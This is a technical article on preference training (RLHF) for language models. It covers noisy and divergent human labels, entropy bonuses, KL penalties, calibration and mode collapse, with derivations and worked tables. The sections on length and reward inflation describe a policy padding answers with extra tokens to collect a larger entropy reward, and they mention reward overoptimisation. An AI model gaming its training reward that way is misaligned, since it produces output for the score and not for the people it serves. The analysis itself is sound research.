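# Entropy bonuses and overconfidence in reinforcement learning from noisy human preferences

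## How preference training works, and what noise and overconfidence mean in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for tasks where most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write a formula for one. The judgements are noisy because people skim, get tired, misread, and hold different views. The trained model nonetheless tends to put nearly all its probability on a few answers, as if everyone had agreed. One proposed remedy is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out.

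The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three kinds of training that now follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text: imitation of sample answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In preference training, where RLHF is the dominant method, the reward is only a stand-in for what people want.

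### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using what became the standard recipe. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. A policy π(y | x) is a model treated as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x.

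The contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each prompt, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give any answer a single score r(x, y). In the last step, the policy produces an answer, the reward model rather than a person scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

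The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the first answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only gaps matter, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training minimises

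$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the answer the labeler chose, y_l the one they rejected, and θ the network's weights. If 100 people judge the same pair and 80 pick the first answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, at which the formula returns exactly 80%. In principle, then, the reward keeps a record of how divided people were.

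Reinforcement learning does not preserve that record on its own. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine two answers, one preferred by 51% of labelers and the other by 49%. Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the policy that maximises expected reward gives the 51% answer every time, because any probability on the other one costs a little reward. InstructGPT's objective therefore also contains a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the reference policy:

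$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce overoptimisation, in which reward-model scores keep rising while true quality falls. They did not add it to preserve minority opinions.

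### Why labels split

Strictly speaking, a preference label is noisy when it differs from the choice the annotator would have made with care. Preference disagreement is a real difference between people about which answer is better, and it remains even when everyone chooses carefully. Writers often treat the two as one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls both mistakes and disagreement label noise. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* that the two are functionally equivalent for an algorithm that seeks one collective preference. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) instead treats flipped labels and variable preferences as separate problems. The distinction is useful because developers want to remove errors, but a 60/40 split between people may be what the model should learn.

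Most of the splits between annotators in two public datasets look like disagreement rather than annotator error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by apparent cause. Differences over how long or detailed an answer should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators missed or weighed differently, accounted for 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the pairs, without asking the annotators for their reasons.

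Some labels express no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but has to give one. Such a rating is hard to call an error, because the person has no careful judgement that it could differ from.

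Systematic bias occurs when many annotators lean the same way for a reason unrelated to quality. Length is the usual example. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers are consistently but only slightly longer than rejected ones, and the evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) indicates that RLHF greatly amplifies this difference. Reward models can rely more on style than people do. In the experiments of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as verbosity and list structure correlated at +0.36 with trained models' choices and at −0.12 with human ones. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some state-of-the-art reward models overcorrect and penalise length. A preference for long answers is also not clearly a mistake, since many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied reflected real differences in taste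 about detail.

The effect of a confident tone is easier to test, because raters' judgments can be checked against facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, although the researchers could not tell which drove the other.

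Reward models can pick up the same weakness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their reward model on a question about how American presidential elections work. The model scored a fluent explanation with wrong numbers far above an honest admission of ignorance. People had written both answers, so the pair was unlike the model's training data, which may partly explain the failure.

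### How often people disagree

Secondary sources sometimes misreport two disagreement rates cited in this literature, 37% and 23%. Xiao and colleagues attribute 37% to InstructGPT, as the rate between annotators, and 23% to Bai and colleagues, as the rate between annotators and researchers, but the primary papers show that these attributions are swapped. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement, and so 37% disagreement, between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers on about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were a poor sample of their data. The 23% is the rate among InstructGPT's held-out labelers, who produced none of the training data. The rate among the labelers who did produce it was 27%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes the 37% to the right dataset but describes it as disagreement between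 raters rather than between raters and researchers.

Other studies report similar figures. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose method InstructGPT followed, covers comparisons of summaries. *HREF* (2024) covers 11 types of instruction and used annotators who had passed a qualification test. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices.

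| Who was compared | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Held-out labelers | 77.3% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| Labelers, on summaries | 72% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| Researchers, on summaries | 73% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
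| Screened annotators, average over 11 task types | 67.0% | *HREF* |
| The same person, three days apart | 68.0% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

The last row rests on only 75 comparisons, but it is some evidence against reading disagreement between people as a difference of values. These participants agreed with their own earlier choices about as often as different people agree with each other elsewhere in the table. They repeated their choice more often when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). On summaries, agreement between researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. The discussion may have exposed mistakes or made people conform.

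An agreement rate alone cannot show whether labelers disagree because they make errors or because their preferences differ. Suppose everyone would choose the same answer if they judged carefully, and each label is independently wrong with probability e. Two labels then match with probability (1−e)² + e², so InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate implies an e of about 16%. Now suppose that nobody makes errors and a share p of people prefer the first answer. Two labels match with probability p² + (1−p)², which has the same form, so the same 72.6% implies a true split of about 84 to 16. Even if errors cause all the disagreement, a disagreement rate of 27% means that about 16% of labels are wrong, not 27%. This distinction matters when interpreting the estimates cited by Cao and colleagues that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy.

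### What errors do to the reward

Let p be the share of people who would prefer the first answer with care, and let each label flip at random with probability e. The share that shows up in the data is

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Cao and colleagues use this observation model, written in terms of an annotator's reliability, 1 − e. The second form shows that flips pull every share towards one half. With e = 0.2, a true 90% appears as 74%, and the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Even a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39.

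If random errors flip each label with a probability e below one half, the better answer still gets the higher reward, but the gap between the two rewards shrinks. A reward model with plenty of data is therefore underconfident about people's careful judgements. Some losses, including the one in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), correct for this shrinkage. But if 74% of labels favour one answer, 74% might also be the true rate of preference, and the correction would then make people seem to agree more than they do.

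Biased errors can do more harm than random ones because they can reverse which answer ranks higher. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a plain correct answer to a confident wrong one if they judged carefully. If the confident tone persuades 30% of that group to choose the wrong answer, and nobody errs in the other direction, the correct answer gets 42% of the labels. With more labels, the reward model would more reliably rank the wrong answer higher.

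Some evidence suggests that real inconsistency is associated with ratings skewed in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent ones did. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is still unclear whether dropping them would produce a better reward model.

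### Entropy and calibration

Policy entropy measures how spread out a policy's answers are. It is the average of −log π over the policy's own outputs:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Suppose a model can answer only "coffee" or "tea". At 50/50 its entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), at 80/20 it is 0.50, at 99/1 it is 0.06, and at certainty it is zero. Real answers consist of many tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time, so entropy per token differs from entropy per whole answer. A policy that averages 0.05 nats per token over 100-token answers has 5 nats per answer, as much as an even choice among about 150 answers.

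Calibration measures whether the spread in a model's probabilities is warranted, which entropy does not. A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right, or how often people share the preference. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, calculated over groups of predictions with similar probabilities and weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A model that gives 90% to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has an expected calibration error of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25. If it had given 70% each time, the figures would be 0 and 0.21.

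Reward models can pass such a test and still misjudge individual pairs. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward models picked the labeler's choice at each size of reward gap, and the accuracy of the one trained only on helpfulness data closely followed the Bradley–Terry curve. Zhang and colleagues found similar reward gaps on contested and agreed pairs, even after training on every annotator's vote. Both findings can hold because a model that gives one response a 75% chance of being chosen, whether annotators all prefer it or split evenly, can be right on average even though the actual rates are 100% and 50%.

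### Three kinds of overconfidence

A policy can be more extreme than the people it learned from. Slocum and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1, a value within the usual range, a policy trained on an 80/20 preference between two answers will give the majority answer 99.9999% of the time if the reference policy assigns both answers equal probability. This comparison is with the distribution of human preferences, so it applies even to questions with no factual answer.

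When a question has a correct answer, confidence is judged against accuracy. A model is overconfident in this sense if only 70% of the answers to which it assigns 95% probability are right, or if it writes that it is 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time. The assigned probability and the written statement are separate outputs and may disagree. Matching people's preferences does not prevent miscalibration. If 80% of labelers favour a false answer, a policy that gives it 80% probability matches their preferences exactly but is badly miscalibrated about the facts. Labelers' preference for a confident tone may add to the problem. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, though they call this evidence preliminary.

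The remaining kind is epistemic uncertainty, which depends on how much evidence supports a reward and shrinks with more data. Eight votes out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 imply the same reward gap, 1.39, but the ten votes are compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to over 90%, while the thousand narrow it to within about three points. A single score can't represent this difference, so training pushes the policy equally hard toward both rewards. In practice, even ten votes per comparison would be unusual. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports usually collecting one label per comparison in order to cover more comparisons, although taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. For a pair with one label, considered alone, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stays finite only because the network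 also learns from other pairs and training is short.

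## What an entropy bonus adds to the training objective

With an entropy bonus, training maximises the expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

H is the entropy over whole answers, and α is the entropy weight. The second form gives each answer its own bonus, which is larger for rarer answers. An answer with probability 1/2 gets a bonus of 0.69α, and one with probability 1/1,000 gets 6.9α. As the policy concentrates on a single answer, that answer's bonus shrinks towards zero.

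### Where the bonus came from

Researchers first used the bonus to keep a policy exploring, not to represent divided opinion. A policy that settles early on the best action found so far stops sampling the alternatives, so it may never find a better one. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, traces the bonus from Williams and Peng (1991) to the standard algorithms for games and robot control. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) and others later developed maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises both reward and entropy over a whole sequence of actions. Even there, randomness was often used only to help training. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that many papers train a random policy and then evaluate its deterministic version.

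Christiano, Leike and colleagues also used an entropy bonus in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an influential early paper. They trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots from people's comparisons of short video clips. For the robots they used an algorithm called TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on that limit to keep the policy exploring. They feared that TRPO would explore too little because their reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, so they adjusted the entropy bonus, the only setting they changed from its usual value. They handled noisy labels separately, by building into the reward model a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

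Shen reports that most current algorithms for language models omit the entropy bonus, and finds that adding it helps them little. Slocum and colleagues note that when reinforcement learning does use a bonus, its weight tends to be orders of magnitude smaller than the weights they use to restore diversity.

### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive it by defining a candidate policy

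$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r = α log π* + α log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \alpha\log Z(x) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the single best policy. Under π*, r − α log π is the same for every answer, so moving probability between answers cannot increase the objective.

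The log-odds between any two answers are then their reward gap divided by α. If there are only two possible answers and people split 80/20 between them, a Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of 1.39. The policy gives the preferred answer 80% of the probability at α = 1, 94% at α = 0.5 and 99.9999% at α = 0.1, so it reproduces the split among people only at α = 1.

Multiplying every reward and the entropy weight α by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged. What matters is the size of α relative to the rewards, so a weight of 0.01 may be large in one training run and negligible in another.

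### Why the pull weakens near certainty

The solution is where training should end up, but the gradient determines how fast it gets there. Take two answers, let p be the probability of the first, and let d = log(p/(1−p)) be its log-odds. Write Δr for the first answer's reward minus the second's. The objective changes with p at the rate Δr − αd, since the slope of the entropy is −d. The probability itself changes with d at the rate p(1−p). Multiplying the two rates gives

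$$\frac{dJ}{dd} = p(1-p)\,\big(\Delta r - \alpha d\big)$$

The reward pushes the log-odds d away from zero with constant strength Δr, and the entropy bonus pushes d back toward zero with strength αd. The two balance at d = Δr/α, which matches the exact solution.

The factor p(1−p) multiplies both the reward and entropy terms of the gradient, and it approaches zero as the policy approaches certainty. With Δr = 1.39 and α = 0.5, the two terms balance at 94%. At 99%, the gradient is about −0.009. At 99.99%, the policy is much further from the balance, yet the gradient is only −0.0003, roughly 28 times weaker. The policy also produces the second answer only once in 10,000 samples. A bonus that would hold a policy at 94% may therefore take a very long time to bring it back from near-certainty.

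### Two ways to implement it

A language model chooses its answer one token at a time, so developers can add the bonus in two ways. These are easy to confuse but optimise different objectives.

In the reward form, the policy writes a complete answer, and the training program adds −α log π(y | x) to the reward model's score. The program treats the total as a constant and raises the answer's probability if the total is above average or lowers it if the total is below. Because −log π(y | x) is the sum of each token's negative log-probability, an early token gets credit for the entropy of everything that follows it.

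In the loss form, the program calculates the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution at each position in the sampled answer. It then adds α times the sum of these entropies, or often their average, to the objective that training maximises, without changing the reward. The bonus flattens the distribution at each position the policy visited, taking the preceding text as given.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, worked out exactly what the loss form omits. They wanted to lower the entropy of a speech recogniser, but the same mathematics with the sign reversed applies to a bonus. Let Ĥ(y) be the sum of the next-token entropies along an answer. Its average over the policy's answers equals the whole-answer entropy, and the gradient of that entropy has two parts:

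$$\nabla H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat H(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \hat H(y)\big]$$

The gradient of the entropy bonus has two parts. The first makes answers that pass through high-entropy positions more probable, and the second raises the entropy at positions already visited. Adding the bonus to the loss gives only the second part, while using −log π of the whole answer as a reward gives the complete gradient.

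The two forms can give very different results. Suppose an answer is either "Yes" alone or "Well" followed by one of 100 endings, and every answer has the same reward. The reward form makes all 101 answers equally likely, so "Well" gets 99% of the probability and the whole-answer entropy is 4.62 nats. The loss form gives "Yes" and "Well" 50% each and makes the 100 endings equally likely, for an entropy of 3.00 nats. Higher entropy is not necessarily better. If the 100 endings all mean "no", the reward form makes "no" almost certain while spreading probability over its wordings.

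The exponential solution holds for whole answers only when the entropy bonus is added to the reward. When the bonus is added to the loss instead, the odds between two next tokens depend on the average reward that follows each one, but not on later entropy, which can be substantial in long answers. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that an early spike in uncertainty may spread from token to token through the rest of the answer.

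The same choice arises with the KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a penalty on the whole answer weights each token by its own log-ratio to the reference policy plus those of all later tokens, while a token-level penalty uses only the token's own. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe a mistake in open-source code that puts the log-probability of the sampled answer directly into the loss and differentiates it. The average gradient is then zero, because the upward and downward pushes cancel. In their small-scale test, the divergence rose during training instead of falling. An entropy bonus written this way would add only noise, so the loss form needs the full next-token distribution at each position.

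Tests outside language models have given mixed results on which implementation works better. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the loss form "naive" and the version that counts later entropy "proper". On Atari games with α = 0.01, the proper version scored the same or possibly higher, even though they had tuned the other settings for the naive one. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found that on simulated control tasks, dropping entropy from the reward and keeping it only in the policy update worked as well or better. Both comparisons measured task scores, which are weak evidence of whether the final probabilities are calibrated.

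### The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

Ordinary RLHF already contains an entropy bonus. Separating the logarithms in the KL penalty gives

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

A KL penalty of weight β is equivalent to an entropy bonus and a cross-entropy penalty, each of weight β. The cross-entropy penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. InstructGPT's training objective, which has a KL penalty, therefore already included an entropy bonus. The near-certain policy that Slocum and colleagues calculate for β = 0.1 also already receives an entropy bonus of that weight.

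Their proposal is to set the two weights separately, with α for the entropy and β for the anchor. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

Standard RLHF sets α = β. In the two-answer example, the anchor adds βd_ref to the reward gap Δr, where d_ref is the reference policy's log-odds, and the trained policy's log-odds settle at d = (Δr + βd_ref)/α.

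Some developers keep the KL penalty and add a separate entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this when training one language model to plant errors in mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. The weights of the two entropy terms add together, so a KL penalty of 0.1 with an extra bonus of 0.1 gives a total α of 0.2. This halves the effect of every reward gap, as intended, but it also takes the square root of the reference policy's probabilities. If the reference policy favours a fluent answer over a garbled one by 99 to 1 and their rewards are equal, the new policy favours it by only about 10 to 1. There are so many possible garbled answers that a small increase in the probability of each could add up.

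Without a reference policy, only the reward distinguishes a sensible rare answer from a nonsensical one. Çağatan and Akgün describe the entropy bonus as lacking the restoring force of a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from its reference and pulls it back. The entropy bonus for an answer grows whenever the policy makes that answer less likely, regardless of where the policy has drifted.

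### Why longer answers collect a larger bonus

Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer answers generally have lower log-probabilities and receive a larger bonus in the reward form. If each token adds 0.5 nats on average, the policy can add 50 nats by padding an answer with 100 extra tokens. With α = 0.05, this raises the reward by 2.5 units, which equals the reward gap at which 92% of people prefer one answer to the other.

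The exact solution has the same problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 times as many strings of 101 tokens as of 100, so the longer strings hold more of the total probability unless reward falls by about 10.8α with each additional token. This happens even though no single answer gets extra probability for its length. If answers could be of any length and their rewards never fell below some floor, Z(x) would be infinite and no best policy would exist. A maximum length makes the sum finite, but the entropy bonus still shifts probability towards answers near that length. The KL penalty largely avoids the problem because the reference policy also gives longer answers lower probabilities, so the two logarithms in the penalty offset each other.

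Researchers saw the same effect in robots and games. Yu and colleagues call it reward inflation and show it in a chain of five positions, where each step carries a penalty of 0.05 and reaching the end stops the episode. An initial entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step turns that penalty into a net reward of 0.09, so with a fixed bonus weight the agent had almost no reason to finish and hardly ever did. In another test, a simulated two-legged robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, which kept the episode going without the penalty for falling. It kept doing this for a long time even after the bonus had shrunk to almost nothing. Schulman and colleagues found that adding a constant to the reward at every step, which encourages longer episodes, greatly affected results on Atari. They suspected that this effect explained the apparent advantage of an entropy bonus in one of their comparisons.

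In language models, *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the effect in the opposite direction, subtracting the summed token entropy from the reward to shorten answers.

The loss form does not directly reward length, because it gives a token no credit for the entropy of later tokens. It can still lengthen answers by making the policy less likely to stop where it otherwise would. For the reward form, Yu and colleagues suggest subtracting a running average from the entropy bonuses. This helped the two-legged robot on easy ground, but on a course with obstacles the robot still did worse than it did with entropy left out of the reward.

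Çağatan and Akgün instead divide by the number of tokens, |y|, and pay −(α/|y|) log π(y | x). Extra tokens then bring in no automatic profit, but the objective is no longer the entropy of whole answers. Training comes to rest when all answers earn the same total, and for two answers of n tokens each, this happens when

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{n\,\Delta r}{\alpha}$$

The effective weight is α/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Without the division by n, setting α = 1 would have reproduced an 80/20 preference. With it, the same setting produces log-odds of 69 for 50-token answers, which is practically certainty. Reproducing the split would require α = 50 for these answers and a different value for answers of another length.

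Dividing the entropy bonus by length does not make it neutral between short and long answers. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that models become more confident towards the end of a text, so longer responses have higher average log-probabilities. This would give longer responses a smaller normalised bonus. *PEAR* (2025) finds the opposite pattern in reasoning models on mathematics problems, where responses with higher average entropy tend to be longer. Harder problems may explain some of that pattern, since they could both make a model less certain and lengthen its responses.

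## When the policy's probabilities match people's preferences

At α = 1, the entropy bonus reproduced the 80/20 split in the two-answer example. Xiao and colleagues call this property preference matching, and it is the strongest argument for the bonus. They want it for questions on which opinions differ. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know how its customers divide, which it can't learn from a model that always names the majority's choice.

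With more than two answers, the best policy at α = 1 makes each answer's probability proportional to e^r. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to many answers. Each answer's probability is the share of people who would rank it first.

### Why the regulariser has to be entropy

Xiao and colleagues start with an unknown regulariser R, a function of an answer's own probability, and ask which R would make the best policy match preferences. For k possible answers with rewards r_i and probabilities π_i, training maximises the sum of π_i(r_i + R(π_i)). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the derivative is the same for every answer:

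$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

If the policy matches preferences, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more gives a differential equation for R:

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR, so integrating twice and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

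C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and the last term always averages kC₂ over the policy's answers, so neither affects which policy is best. Only −log π matters, and its average is the whole-answer entropy, which must have a weight of 1.

The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. It rules out the ordinary Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, whose reference term differs from answer to answer, unless the reference policy assigns every answer the same probability. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same family does not remove the reference policy's influence. The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues offer a version for other models of preference, but one step of its proof holds only when preference depends exponentially on reward.

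Two other papers derive an entropy term from different setups. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when training on comparisons of single actions, minimising the preference loss recovers the best policy for reward plus entropy. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that people's choices depend directly on the probabilities of an ideal language model, with no separate reward, and derives the RLHF objective with an extra entropy term. Under this assumption, ordinary RLHF does not converge on the ideal model as data accumulate, even with β tuned for each amount of data, but the version with the extra entropy term does. Both papers assume a Bradley–Terry form, as Xiao and colleagues do, so the three results are not independent evidence that real preferences behave this way.

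### How the weight and the reference policy distort the shares

Slocum and colleagues reach the same condition by treating training as a way of adding up votes. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four options receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. With a reference policy that treats the options equally, a policy trained with weight α raises each share to the power 1/α and rescales the results to sum to one:

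| Option | α = 1 (the survey's shares) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 55% | 80.7% | over 99.99% |
| Expand education and training | 20% | 10.7% | 0.004% |
| Universal basic income | 15% | 6.0% | 0.0002% |
| Cut taxes on the wealthy | 10% | 2.7% | under 0.0001% |

Slocum and colleagues say the KL weight β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference shares to a power between 10 and 100. This is why an 80/20 preference became a 99.9999% probability at β = 0.1.

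The amplification is exponential in the reward gap, so even a trivial gap can decide which answer the policy gives. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that at β = 0.001, a weight they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. On a Bradley–Terry scale, only 52.5% of people would prefer the better answer at that gap. They note that a bonus on entropy alone has the same problem. Mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one kind of answer, is then the correct solution to the objective, and better optimisation would not prevent it.

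Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the expected-reward term, which the penalty opposes. The second account is more accurate, because removing the penalty would make the policy fully certain. At the usual weights, the entropy bonus inside the penalty is far too small to preserve the shares of people's preferences.

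The reference policy also distorts the shares. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of any weight keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy. They tested this by rewarding a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, equally for writing "1" or "2". In all but one run, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, most often "1", which it had favoured at the start. The runs that settled on "2" cannot have reached the best policy, which would have kept "1" ahead, so something in the training process must also have narrowed the policy.

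Setting α = 1 does not make the policy match people's preferences exactly if a weak anchor remains. Suppose 80% of people prefer an answer that the reference policy disfavours by 99 to 1. The trained policy gives that answer a probability of 72% with an anchor of weight 0.1, and 4% with an anchor of weight 1. Longer answers make the mismatch worse. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers, the reference policy usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair, perhaps because the answers differed in length. If two answers' log-probabilities differ by 50 nats, an anchor of weight 0.1 shifts the log-odds by 5, while an 80/20 preference contributes only 1.39. Exact matching therefore requires removing the anchor, but the anchor also keeps the text coherent.

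### What label errors do to the right weight

The case for α = 1 also assumes that the labels record what people prefer. If 20% of labels flip at random, a true 80% preference appears as 68%. The reward model learns a gap of 0.75 instead of 1.39, and a policy trained at α = 1 gives the preferred answer 68%. To restore 80%, the weight has to shrink in the same proportion as the gap:

$$\alpha = \frac{\log(0.68/0.32)}{\log(0.80/0.20)} \approx 0.54$$

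A single weight cannot undo the errors for every question, because flips compress large gaps more than small ones:

| Preference with care | Share of labels, and policy at α = 1 | Policy at α = 0.54 | Weight that would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 61% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 74% | 87% | 0.48 |
| 99% | 79% | 92% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 80% | 93% | none above zero |

The compromise works well where people are divided, but where they agree, it leaves 7% of the probability on an answer that nobody would choose after careful thought. The developer also has to know the error rate, because the same weight turns a genuine 68/32 split into 80/20.

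Another option is to correct the reward and leave α at 1. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training loss for flipped labels that adjusts to each comparison. In principle, a loss that used the true flip rate could restore every share in the table, which no choice of α can do.

If the errors are biased in one direction, a smaller α does harm. In the earlier example, a confident tone swayed labelers, and the correct answer got only 42% of the labels. The policy gives that answer 42% of the time at α = 1 and only 36% at α = 0.54.

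### The same labels can call for different policies

Suppose 80% of labels favour answer A and 20% favour answer B. If the question is whether to suggest coffee (A) or tea (B), the split may reflect a real difference in taste, and a policy that suggests tea a fifth of the time represents people well. If instead A is the only correct answer and each labeler errs with probability 20%, the same split produces the same reward model and policy. At α = 1, that policy gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time.

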